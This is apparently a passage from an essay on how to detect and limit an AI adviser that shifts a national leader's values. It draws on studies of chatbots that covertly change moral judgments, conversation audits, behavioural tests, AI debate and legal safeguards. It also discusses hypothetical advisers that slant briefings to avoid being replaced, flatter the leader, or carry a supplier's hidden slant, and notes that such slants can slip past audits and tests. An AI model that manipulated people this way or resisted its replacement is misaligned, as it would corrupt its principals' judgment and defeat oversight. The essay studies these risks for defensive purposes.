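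Verdicts on invented cases can be more precise than statements of principle. Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, used 20 moral dilemmas and a method known as process dissociation. In some dilemmas, harming someone would produce a better result overall, and in others it would not. A person who cares about rules against harm objects in both kinds, while a person who cares only about results objects only when the harm does no good. Suppose the president at first rejects harm in 90% of the cases where it does no good and 40% of the cases where it does. Her concern for results is

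0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5

and her attachment to rules is

0.4 ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 0.8

If the figures are 70% and 20% in her sixth year, her concern for results is still 0.5, but her attachment to rules has halved to 0.4. Counting harsh verdicts would show that she had become harsher, but not why.

Both methods can fail because the president knows she is answering for the record, and she may ask her adviser to help with the answers. Her decisions are harder to fake because they have consequences, but there are few of them.

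### How many decisions it takes

In an invented example, a president chooses the harsh option in 40% of her decisions about protests before she gets an AI adviser and in 55% afterwards. Researchers usually plan a study to have a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing changed and an 80% chance of detecting a real change. The number of decisions they need in each period is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

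where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of harsh decisions before and after, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% and 0.84 to the 80%. Here that gives

n = 7.84 × (0.24 + 0.2475) ÷ 0.0225 ≈ 170

At 20 such decisions a year, the researchers would need eight and a half years of decisions from before the adviser arrived and another eight and a half from after. With only three years and 60 decisions on each side, the smallest rise they could reliably detect would be from 40% to about 65%.

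Gradual drift is even harder to detect. If the share rose steadily from 40% to 55% over the whole period, the average would be about 44% in the first half and 51% in the second. The researchers would need about 690 decisions in each half.

The formula also assumes that the cases are comparable. If protests became more violent, a president with unchanged values would probably make harsh decisions more often. Speeches would supply more material, perhaps several hundred a year, but if the adviser drafts them, researchers would partly be measuring the adviser's values.

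### Separating the adviser from everything else

Experimenters isolate the effect of one influence on people by assigning them to different influences at random. Lyu and colleagues recorded 124 people's verdicts on the dilemmas, and a week later had each person discuss the same dilemmas with one of two versions of GPT-4o. One version argued from moral rules and the other from consequences, and people came to put more weight on whichever one their version had argued from.

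Right after the conversations, the groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in attachment to rules and 0.98 in concern for results. Two weeks later, the gaps were 0.53 and 0.73. Lyu and colleagues describe the decay as slight, which seems to understate the drop in the first gap. Participants answered the same dilemmas each time, so some may have remembered their earlier conclusions. But in a second experiment, the shifts carried over to people's views of social policies, which is harder to explain by memory.

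In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) compared each participant's moral ratings before and after conversations with two chatbots. Fifty-three people rated how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale. They discussed four of the acts with a chatbot secretly instructed to shift their ratings, and four with a chatbot that avoided moral questions. When the first chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and was 6.8 two weeks later. When it argued for strictness, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and was 4.7 two weeks later. Ratings of the four acts discussed with the second chatbot barely changed.

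The chatbot argued for leniency when a participant's first rating was high and for strictness when it was low, so some extreme ratings might have moved towards the middle by chance. Teng and colleagues report that further analysis ruled this out. Participants found the two chatbots equally likable and convincing, which they take as a sign that nobody noticed the attempt to influence them. This evidence is indirect, because participants could have noticed the attempt and still liked the chatbot.

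Participants' views on how severely to punish the acts changed much less consistently than their moral ratings. If a president's moral views changed in the same way, her pardons might show almost no sign of it.

A government could borrow this design by dividing policy subjects at random, with the AI adviser briefing the president on twenty and civil servants briefing her on another twenty. If her values shifted only on the adviser's subjects, the adviser would be the likely cause. But a belief in term limits does not belong to any one subject, and alarming reports about policing could affect how she reads a report about schools.

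Alternatively, a coin toss each Monday could decide who prepares that week's reports. This would reveal effects that come and go within a week, but not a change that had built up over six years, which would be present no matter who prepared the reports. The president might also refuse to give up the adviser. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) found in experiments that people who shared their emotions with an AI became more likely to choose an AI over a human the next time.

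Researchers could study more people by comparing officials. If 200 senior officials each used one of two advisers for a year, researchers could reliably detect a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations between the groups, smaller than the gaps Lyu and colleagues found after two weeks. Someone would have to assign the advisers at random, because officials who already favoured tough policies might choose the tougher adviser. A clear difference would be good reason to suspect the president's adviser, though it would not prove that the president herself had changed.

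### Predicting what would have happened

When researchers can't run an experiment, they can try to estimate how a person would have developed under a different influence. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to do this for systems that choose what people see online. The method trains a model on records of what earlier systems showed people and what those people chose. The model infers each person's preferences from their choices and learns how preferences tend to change after people see different content. It can then simulate how the same people's preferences would change under a new system before any company releases it.

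The researchers compare the predicted change with "safe shifts", changes they trust not to be especially harmful. One candidate is no change at all from the person's initial preferences. Another is how the person's preferences would have developed if a system had picked items at random, which serves as a practical stand-in for the no-AI baseline. They measure the distance from a safe shift as

D = Σₜ E[xₜ · uₜ − xₜ · uₜˢᵃᶠᵉ]

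xₜ is the item the person chooses at step t, uₜ is her preferences under the system, and uₜˢᵃᶠᵉ is her preferences under the safe shift. Each product is the value she would place on the item, and E averages over what might happen. The distance is large when a person enjoys things she would not have enjoyed under the safe shift. For example, if the changed president rates a year of flattering briefings 7 and her original self would have rated them 3, that year adds 4 to the distance.

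The same comparison can guide training. Carroll and colleagues gave a system equal credit for satisfying people's current preferences, their initial ones and the ones they would have developed with random selections. They tested this on simulated users, with the following scores for systems that planned ahead:

| Preferences used to score the system | Ordinary training | Training with the penalty |
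|---|---|---|
| Current | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| With random selections | −1.09 | 4.57 |
| Total | 6.33 | 16.05 |

The penalised system scored about 30% lower on current preferences but far higher on the other two measures. These figures come from a version of the test in which the researchers knew exactly how the simulated users' preferences worked. When the method had to learn this from users' choices, it still ranked the penalised system higher, but it overestimated the other system's total at 7.17, when the true figure was 3.36.

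Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that real people are more complicated than their simulated ones, and that they designed the simulation so that a system would gain by shifting preferences. The method also needs an assumption about how preferences lead to choices.

This method has no clean baseline for a ruler. The researchers had 10,000 recorded sequences of choices, but a country has only one president. Random posts may be a reasonable substitute for having no recommender system, but thirty cables drawn at random from several thousand might not include the one reporting an invasion. The president's initial values are also a poor baseline, because a good president learns from experience.

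Briefings from civil servants are probably the fairest comparison for an AI adviser's briefings, though civil servants have their own leanings. A ruler's decisions also affect the events she reads about later. If civil servants had briefed her, she might have handled a protest differently in her second year, and by her sixth she would have been governing a somewhat different country.

### Searching the conversations

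An audit of stored conversations examines the influence itself, so it does not need a record of the president's earlier values. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma and colleagues used two Claude models to audit their 1.5 million Claude conversations, all from 12 to 19 December 2025. One model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A more capable model then rated the potential of each remaining conversation to distort the user's beliefs, value judgments or actions as none, mild, moderate or severe. For value judgments, "none" meant that Claude helped the user clarify their own values, "moderate" that it acted as an arbiter of right and wrong, and "severe" that the user systematically handed moral judgment over to it.

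More than 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human's rating, although that is a loose standard on a four-level scale. The rates of severe cases below come from Anthropic's own summary of the study.

| What the AI could distort | Severe potential | Signs that it had happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 1,300 conversations | About 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgments | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
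| Actions | 1 in 6,000 | About 1 in 5,600 |

The last column can exceed the severe rate because the researchers also looked for these signs in conversations with moderate potential. About 3% of conversations on legal and government topics had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with roughly 8% of those on relationships and lifestyle. Claude seldom had to pressure users, who asked it who was right or what they should do and rarely disagreed with its moral verdicts.

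The researchers also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential became more common over that period, but the researchers could not tell whether the cause was the models, the users or the kinds of people who left ratings. In this sample, conversations with signs that Claude had actually distorted a value judgment, which often included regret, received fewer thumbs-up than average. The method would therefore work best on a president who had begun to regret her decision, when she would least need an auditor to point out the problem.

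Another limit is that Sharma and colleagues rated each conversation separately and could not follow a user from one to the next. In Version C, where the adviser chose reports to avoid being replaced, there might be no single briefing that looks severe. Sharma and colleagues recommend studying people over many sessions and running randomised trials.

Auditors of a president's AI adviser would also need the reports it left out. Suppose 10% of the available reports concern unrest, but 12% of the ones she reads do. If she reads 10,950 reports in a year, about 1,314 would concern unrest, instead of the 1,095 expected from a random selection. Chance alone would typically move the total by about 31, so auditors could easily detect the difference. They would still have to decide whether the adviser's selection was slanted, because an honest adviser might also pass on more reports of unrest if they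 were more important than average.

The supplier may control access to the conversations. Anthropic (2026) describes a pilot in which groups from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, designed their own studies of about 250,000 conversations each. Claude answered the researchers' questions about every conversation, and they saw only the combined results. If a question was badly worded, Claude could sort conversations into misleading categories, and the error was hard to catch because nobody could read the originals. According to Anthropic's appendix, the pilot excluded customers who use its business plans or build on its models directly, and a government would probably buy an adviser in one of these ways. In Version D, where the company slanted the briefings, an audit on these terms would also rely on the company's own model to find the slant.

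### Testing the adviser instead of the ruler

Auditors can test the adviser far more often than they can observe the president. They could invent thousands of presidents, give the adviser the same pool of reports for each, and change one detail, such as whether the likely successor plans to replace the adviser. If the adviser selects more alarming reports when its replacement is likely, the changed detail must be the cause, because everything else is the same. Auditors can't make this comparison with a real president, because they can't repeat part of her time in office with one detail changed.

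This approach also makes it easier to collect a large enough sample. Under the same formula, distinguishing a 50% share of alarming selections from a 51% share takes about 39,200 selections on each side. Copies of the adviser working in parallel could produce them quickly, while a president who made 20 relevant decisions a year would need 1,960 years.

Researchers have already tested models this way on foreign policy. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025) found that Llama 3.1 8B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Qwen2 72B recommended escalation significantly more than other models did. Models also often recommended less escalation and intervention for China and Russia than for the United States and the United Kingdom. Newer models have since replaced these, but the researchers found the differences without needing a leader's cooperation.

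However, tests with simulated principals can miss a slant. *Unknown Unknowns* (2026) warns that hidden steering may appear only with particular phrasings, for particular kinds of users, or sporadically. An adviser that slants its reports only for a president with certain habits might pass every test on invented presidents who lack them. Auditors could reduce this risk by basing some invented presidents on the real one, but they would need to know a good deal about her private conversations.

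The tests also cannot establish that the adviser changed anyone. Akbulut and colleagues distinguish process harm, which manipulation causes by subverting a person's reasoning, from outcome harm, which depends on whether the person changes and is worse off. Because the tests use invented presidents, they can reveal an attempt at manipulation but not its effect on real people. Evidence of an attempt may be enough for a government deciding whether to keep the adviser.

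### Judging the influence

The experiments on moral judgment show that people can still dispute whether an influence was legitimate after researchers have established a change and its cause. The chatbot that argued from consequences in Lyu and colleagues' study did roughly what some philosophy teachers do, and a participant might reasonably say it taught her something. Teng and colleagues' chatbot is easier to condemn because the participant's first rating determined which side it argued. It fits Klenk's description of a manipulator who does not care whether people see good reasons.

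Investigators could turn some of the philosophers' tests into procedures. Colburn's test is whether an influence would still work if the person knew about it. Investigators could show the president how the adviser chose her reports and ask whether she still wants to stay. If she changes her mind, the influence was probably covert. If she doesn't, the result is less informative, because after six years she may have found other reasons for staying. Christman's test is whether she would have resisted the influence. She could help investigators apply it by recording in her first month which kinds of influence she would accept.

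### Who would bring the charge

A president who is content with her adviser has no reason to order an investigation. Her staff and any auditor she can dismiss may fear for their jobs. Her opponents would be eager to investigate, but they would benefit from finding manipulation whether or not it had occurred. The members of Congress who demanded the White House's chatbot records, for instance, were Trump's political opponents.

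Opponents could produce a false charge without inventing any data. Suppose they check 20 unrelated measures of the president's decisions and speeches, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm. If her values have not changed at all, the chance that at least one measure suggests otherwise is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

They could publish that measure and leave out the rest. A ruler could use the same tactic against them, claiming that AI had manipulated the voters who rejected her and that their votes did not express what they really wanted.

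A legislature could make such charges harder to abuse by choosing the measures, the auditors and the threshold for a finding before an election, when neither party knows whose president the rules will apply to. The auditors would need fixed terms and a budget the president could not cut. They should publish every result, including when they find no change.

The penalty matters as much as the procedure. If a finding could remove a president from office, her opponents would have a strong reason to seek one, and she would have as strong a reason to obstruct the audit. If it led only to replacing the adviser, both would have less at stake. The president would keep her powers and, at least at first, her wish to stay in office, and parliament would have to decide whether to reconsider the laws it had passed at her request.

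## Whether several or opposed advisers protect a ruler

If an audit finds that the president's AI adviser slanted its briefings, she could replace it with several advisers and have them argue in front of her. A single replacement would leave her just as dependent on one source. Francis Bacon expected rival counsellors to watch one another, and researchers have since studied when rivalry improves advice.

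### Multiple advocacy

In *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy* (1972), Alexander George argued that a president should use officials' disagreements instead of suppressing them. His system, multiple advocacy, requires that advocates cover the range of serious options, that they have comparable resources, and that someone correct faults in the process before they affect the president's choice.

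George gave the last job, managing the debate, to the national security adviser. To stay neutral, this manager should not also recommend policies, defend them in public, carry them out or protect the president's political interests. The president's AI adviser breaks this rule because every morning it both chooses her thirty reports and recommends what to do about them.

Resources include the president's trust and access to her, as well as staff and information. AI adds another inequality, because Hackenburg and colleagues found that its lead over coached debaters came from writing more and faster. A government following George's advice could limit an AI adviser to the length and speed a human could manage whenever it argues against an official. It could also give the official his own AI system, though he might come to depend on it as the president does on hers.

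Debate also takes time. George noted that crises strain multiple advocacy while making balanced discussion more important. An adviser could therefore avoid debate by presenting each decision as urgent.

The historical evidence is encouraging but hard to interpret. In his *Rejoinder* to a critic, George listed the Cuban missile crisis and the 1954 American decision not to intervene in Indochina among the cases in which multiple advocacy had helped. But he acknowledged that the government had very poor information about Indochina, so advisers can debate vigorously while knowing little. A later review, *Harnessing Conflict in Foreign Policy Making* (2002), concluded that the practices associated with multiple advocacy had helped uncover avoidable errors, but were hard to evaluate because governments had applied them unevenly.

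### Sincere and assigned opponents

If all the president's advisers agree, she could order one of them to play devil's advocate. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth has found that this works less well than having an adviser who really disagrees.

Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes one of her experiments, in which participants discussed how much compensation to award in a case. Each participant favoured a low award and learned that two others agreed. In some groups, another person argued for a high award, either because he believed in it or because the experimenter had asked him to play devil's advocate. The researchers wrote the same arguments for both kinds of dissenter in advance, so any difference in participants' thinking had to come from whether they believed the dissent was sincere.

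*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate. Participants knew that one kind privately agreed with the assigned position and another privately disagreed, but they did not know what the third believed. People produced more and better solutions with the sincere dissenter than with any of the devil's advocates. Earlier work had suggested that a devil's advocate mainly prompts people to defend what they already think. In an interview with Behavioral Scientist, *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth said that it is impossible to argue properly with someone who is pretending.

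This is a problem for AI systems assigned to argue against a ruler. If the president orders an AI system to argue for her retirement, she knows it would argue for a third term just as readily. A minister who thinks she should retire, and risks his job by telling her, is harder to dismiss as someone doing an exercise. However, Nemeth's experiments measured how people thought and what solutions they found. An assigned opponent might still help the president catch a factual error, such as a missing report, because whether the report is missing doesn't depend on what the person pointing it out believes.

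### Advisers with something to gain

In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), the economists Milgrom and Roberts consider advisers who each want to influence a decision, and assume that the decision-maker can verify whatever they tell her. She may then not need competing advisers if she is sophisticated and knows both what information is relevant and what each adviser wants. For example, a president who knows that every province files a weekly security report, and that her adviser wants her to worry, can assume that any province missing from her briefing is calm.

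If a ruler lacks this knowledge, competition between advisers is not generally enough to protect her. It helps most when the advisers' interests are sufficiently opposed, because each then has a reason to reveal what the other leaves out. The president in Version C does not know that her adviser has an interest. She would need a rival adviser with an interest in showing her the missing reports.

In *A Model of Expertise*, Krishna and Morgan (1999) consider advisers whose claims the ruler cannot verify. In their main example, the best size for some action, say a troop deployment, is a number θ between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Two advisers know θ, but the ruler does not. She chooses a size y and loses (y − θ)². Adviser i loses (y − θ − bᵢ)², where bᵢ is his bias, so he always wants a deployment bᵢ larger than the one that is best for her.

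Suppose the ruler has one adviser with a bias of 1/40. If she believed every number he gave her, he would exaggerate by 1/40, so he can credibly tell her only which range θ falls in. The most informative set of ranges is 0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.3, 0.3 to 0.6 and 0.6 to 1. She picks the middle of the range he names. When θ is 0.3, he would like her to choose 0.325, which is equally far from the middles of the two neighboring ranges, 0.2 and 0.45, so he gains nothing by lying on either side of that boundary.

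Krishna and Morgan's example adds a second adviser, who also wants larger deployments, with a bias of 1/9. In the outcome they describe, the boundaries between the ranges move to about 0.006, 0.122 and 0.339. A range of length L contributes L³/12 to the ruler's expected loss, so the totals are

One adviser: (0.1³ + 0.2³ + 0.3³ + 0.4³) ÷ 12 ≈ 0.008

Two advisers: (0.006³ + 0.117³ + 0.217³ + 0.661³) ÷ 12 ≈ 0.025

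Adding the second adviser triples the ruler's expected loss in this outcome, although both advisers know the exact answer. Krishna and Morgan prove that she never benefits from consulting two advisers with biases in the same direction. If the biases are opposed, consulting both helps unless both are extremists, in which case she learns nothing. The 2001 version of *A model of expertise* adds that an extended debate with rebuttals can lead opposed advisers to reveal everything they know.

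*Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2017) shows that whether more competition produces more information depends on what information each sender is able to provide. Roughly, if each sender can add any information that the senders could have provided together, competition is sure to reveal at least as much as collusion would. For the president, this means that a rival adviser needs access to all of the several thousand daily reports. A rival that sees only the thirty she receives can dispute what they mean but cannot tell her what is missing. In a laboratory test, also called *Competition in Persuasion* (Wu and Ye, 2021), two competing senders revealed more in total than a single sender did.

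### When the listener's preferences can change

All of these models hold the listener's preferences fixed, which is exactly what is in doubt for the president. Suppose an adviser has a bias of 0.4. On his own he can tell her nothing she would believe, so she chooses 0.5 every time and loses an average of 1/12, or about 0.083. Now suppose he persuades her to want what he wants. He no longer has any reason to lie, so he tells her θ exactly and she chooses θ + 0.4. By her new preferences she loses nothing, but by her original ones she loses

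0.4² = 0.16

In the model, he would now count as perfectly loyal. An adviser who still shared her original preferences would appear to have a bias of −0.4, and she might dismiss him for it. Smaller changes can be harmless. If the adviser with a bias of 1/40 changed her preferences by that amount, she would lose only about 0.0006 by her original standard, and exact information would help her more than the small bias would hurt her.

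Opposed advisers could protect a ruler's values if each resisted the other's attempts to change them. They could also compete to change them, and the more persuasive one would win. The models cannot show which is more likely, because advisers in them cannot affect the ruler's preferences.

### AI debate

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Two equally capable systems argue for opposing answers, and a person or a weaker AI model decides which is right. Each side is meant to expose the other's errors.

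Early tests of debate had mixed results. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recount that short debates about a text did not help judges in 2022. Debate later outperformed consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer, when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. In 2024, researchers found that without such a hidden text, debate did not consistently do better than letting judges answer on their own.

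More recent results are somewhat better for human judges. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested debate on disputed factual claims, including some about COVID-19, on which many people already had strong opinions. Debate improved judges' accuracy by 6.9% overall, while consultancy reduced it by 1.3%.

Carro and colleagues collected 507 judgments from people on scientific and technological subjects that few of them knew well, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. About half the judges began with a false general belief about the subject. The judges chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The researchers also tested AI models as judges.

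| Judge and method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| One person, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| One person, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Groups of people, debate and a weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |

The drop for Claude Sonnet 4 and the small change under consultancy could both be due to chance. Debate clearly helped people, but individual judges were still wrong more than 40% of the time after a debate, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. The debaters were assigned their roles, so assigned opposition can improve factual judgments even if it stimulates less original thinking than a sincere dissenter does.

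For debate to help, the judge has to check what the debaters claim. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had one AI model solve coding and logic problems, another criticise the solutions, and a weaker one judge them. Adding the critic raised the judge's accuracy score by 7 to 16 points in three of five combinations of models and made no difference in the other two. It helped where the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge tested the critic's objections. Where it made no difference, judges took the objections as evidence in themselves and checked less than when there was no critic.

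The benefit came mainly from judges endorsing fewer wrong answers, and a single independent critique produced nearly all of it. This would make debate practical for a busy ruler, because the president could read one page from a rival adviser on what was wrong with the briefing instead of following a long argument every morning. But the page would probably do little good if she only noted that the two advisers disagreed. Her staff would have to look up the reports in dispute.

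### Debating what to value

The researchers could measure accuracy because they knew the right answers. If two advisers debate whether unrest has risen in the provinces, officials can eventually settle the question by counting incidents, but no count can settle how much the president should mind outstaying her term. Elasky and colleagues do not claim that their results extend to questions whose answers nobody can readily check.

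Debates about values may also be prone to what researchers call judge hacking, in which a debater wins by exploiting the judge's biases. Suppose a developer rewards two systems for winning debates before the president. A debater that flatters her on a factual question risks losing when the facts come out, but she decides who wins a debate about values, so the debater that best appeals to what she already wants may win every time. Training on her verdicts would then resemble the training on her approval in Version B. The order of speaking could also matter. Carro and colleagues had their debaters write simultaneously because earlier evidence suggested that judges can favour whoever speaks second.

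A defender of debate can point out that many disputes about values depend partly on facts. One adviser might argue that the president should stay because only she can finish the school reform. If the opposing adviser showed that her likely successor voted for the reform, she might notice that she wants to stay just as much as before. The debate would not settle whether she should keep that wish, but it would remove a false reason for it. Opposing advisers can also remind her of arguments she once found convincing. This could help her recognise that her values have changed, provided that the developers reward the debaters for accuracy and not for winning her verdict.

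### Advisers with the same flaw

Several advisers can be more reliable than any one of them, but only if they make different mistakes. Suppose the president has three AI advisers that check one another's briefings, and each misses a slant 20% of the time. If their misses are independent, the chance that all three miss it is

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8%

Now suppose a shared flaw accounts for half of each adviser's misses. In 10% of cases the flaw makes all three miss the slant. In the other 90%, each misses it independently with a probability of 1/9, which keeps its overall rate at 20%. The chance that all three miss it is

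0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)³ ≈ 10.1%

This is about thirteen times the earlier figure, although no adviser has become less accurate. Adding a hundred more advisers with the same flaw could not bring it below 10%. Halving the shared flaw while keeping each adviser's overall error rate at 20% would reduce it to about 5.4%. A government would therefore gain more from one adviser that fails in a different way than from many more with the same flaw.

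Systems from one supplier may share training data, a reward model and, in Version D, the company's deliberate slant. Buying from several companies would help with the slant, but it might help less with faults that come from common training methods. Both Meta's and Google's models, for example, learned harmful behaviour from training on users' approval, and sycophancy is widespread. These results suggest AI advisers from different makers could flatter the president in similar ways, but they don't measure how often the advisers would miss the same slant in the same briefing. The shared half in the calculation is an invented figure. Models differ in other respects, including how readily they recommend escalation in a foreign crisis.

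Discussion among similar advisers may add another error. In experiments by Carro and colleagues, when panels of similar judges deliberated, a minority with the right answer gave it up more often than a minority with the wrong answer corrected it. The pattern reversed in diverse panels. The president should therefore get each adviser's view separately before letting them confer, as Hobbes recommended for human counsellors. She should also have at least one source that doesn't use AI, which is less likely to share the models' faults.

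### The ruler chooses whom to hear

Even good rival advisers protect the president only while she keeps listening to them. *Presidential Decision Making* (Pfiffner, 2005) cites research finding that most American presidents begin with a fairly formal process for developing policy but eventually rely on a few trusted advisers. It contrasts Dwight Eisenhower, who wanted officials with different views to debate in front of him, with Lyndon Johnson, who, according to a colleague's memorandum, wanted "no more divisions of opinion, no more bickering".

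Johnson's vice-president, Hubert Humphrey, opposed bombing North Vietnam in 1965. According to an account that George cites, the White House then excluded him from its inner councils for some months, until he decided to rejoin the team. Critics can also lose influence while still attending meetings. George cites another writer who described how devil's advocates on Vietnam became "domesticated", with their dissent an expected part of meetings.

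George's neutral manager is supposed to prevent this, but Destler (1972) objected in *Comment* that George had defined the job carefully while paying little attention to how the manager would get the power to do it. A manager in the White House gets most of that power from the president's confidence. If the president tires of hearing from critics, she can replace a manager who insists that she hear them.

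The president could end up with a flatterer even if no developer trained one. Suppose she starts with five AI advisers, one of them especially agreeable, and each year she drops the one she likes least. By the fifth year only the agreeable one remains. Her choices have had the same effect as training on her ratings did in Version B. Each dismissal might also look reasonable, because advisers that warn her of danger will sometimes be wrong.

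### Protections she cannot remove alone

Some protections work even if the president prefers the flatterer, because the law imposes them on her. A term limit is the simplest. A court enforcing it only has to count years, so nobody has to decide whether her wish to stay is authentic. But it also removes the president in Version A, who changed her mind on good evidence. It does nothing about her other values while she is in office, and her successor may inherit the same adviser. Parliament can also change the limit at her request. A rule that any longer limit applies only to future presidents would take away her personal gain from the change, but it would also prevent a country from keeping a leader it needs in an emergency.

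The law could also guarantee the president advice from people who don't use AI. A small office would receive the original reports and brief her once a week, and she could neither dismiss its head nor refuse the briefing. If 3,000 reports arrive each day and one official can read 200, fifteen officials could read them all. A government could afford that, but the officials would be slower than an AI system and would probably miss patterns spread across thousands of documents. They would also have political opinions, and a head whom the president can't dismiss could abuse the position. The ban on AI would be hard to enforce if staff had chatbots on their phones. The president could also attend the briefings without listening, so the office would have to produce work she took seriously.

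A compulsory delay before acts that are hard to reverse, such as changing the constitution or dissolving a court, would give other people time to object. It might also let the adviser's influence fade, as long as the ruler spent that time away from the adviser. A delay does little harm when the act is a constitutional change, which can usually wait, but great harm when an army is crossing the border. An exception for emergencies would be necessary, but an adviser trying to avoid the delay would then have a reason to persuade the ruler that there was an emergency.

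Disclosure rules would let others notice what the president does not. They could require the government to tell a parliamentary committee which AI systems brief her, who supplies them, whether the suppliers train them on her ratings, and what rules the systems use to select reports. This would be most useful in Version B, where nobody is hiding anything and an outsider might see the fault at once. In Version D the company could lie, though it would then risk a penalty. In Version C the developers may not know the adviser's aim, in which case they could not disclose it. Disclosure would also reduce secrecy. A foreign government that learned how the adviser selects reports could plant ones the adviser was likely to choose, and the president might ask fewer frank questions. Confidential disclosure to the committee would reduce these risks, but the public would have to rely on the committee's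 members.

A president with a loyal majority in parliament could repeal any of these laws, so a country might require a larger majority for repeal, or an election before a repeal takes effect. These requirements would also make it harder for later citizens to change the laws for good reasons, so a constitution can lock in a country's earlier values much as an AI adviser can lock in a ruler's.
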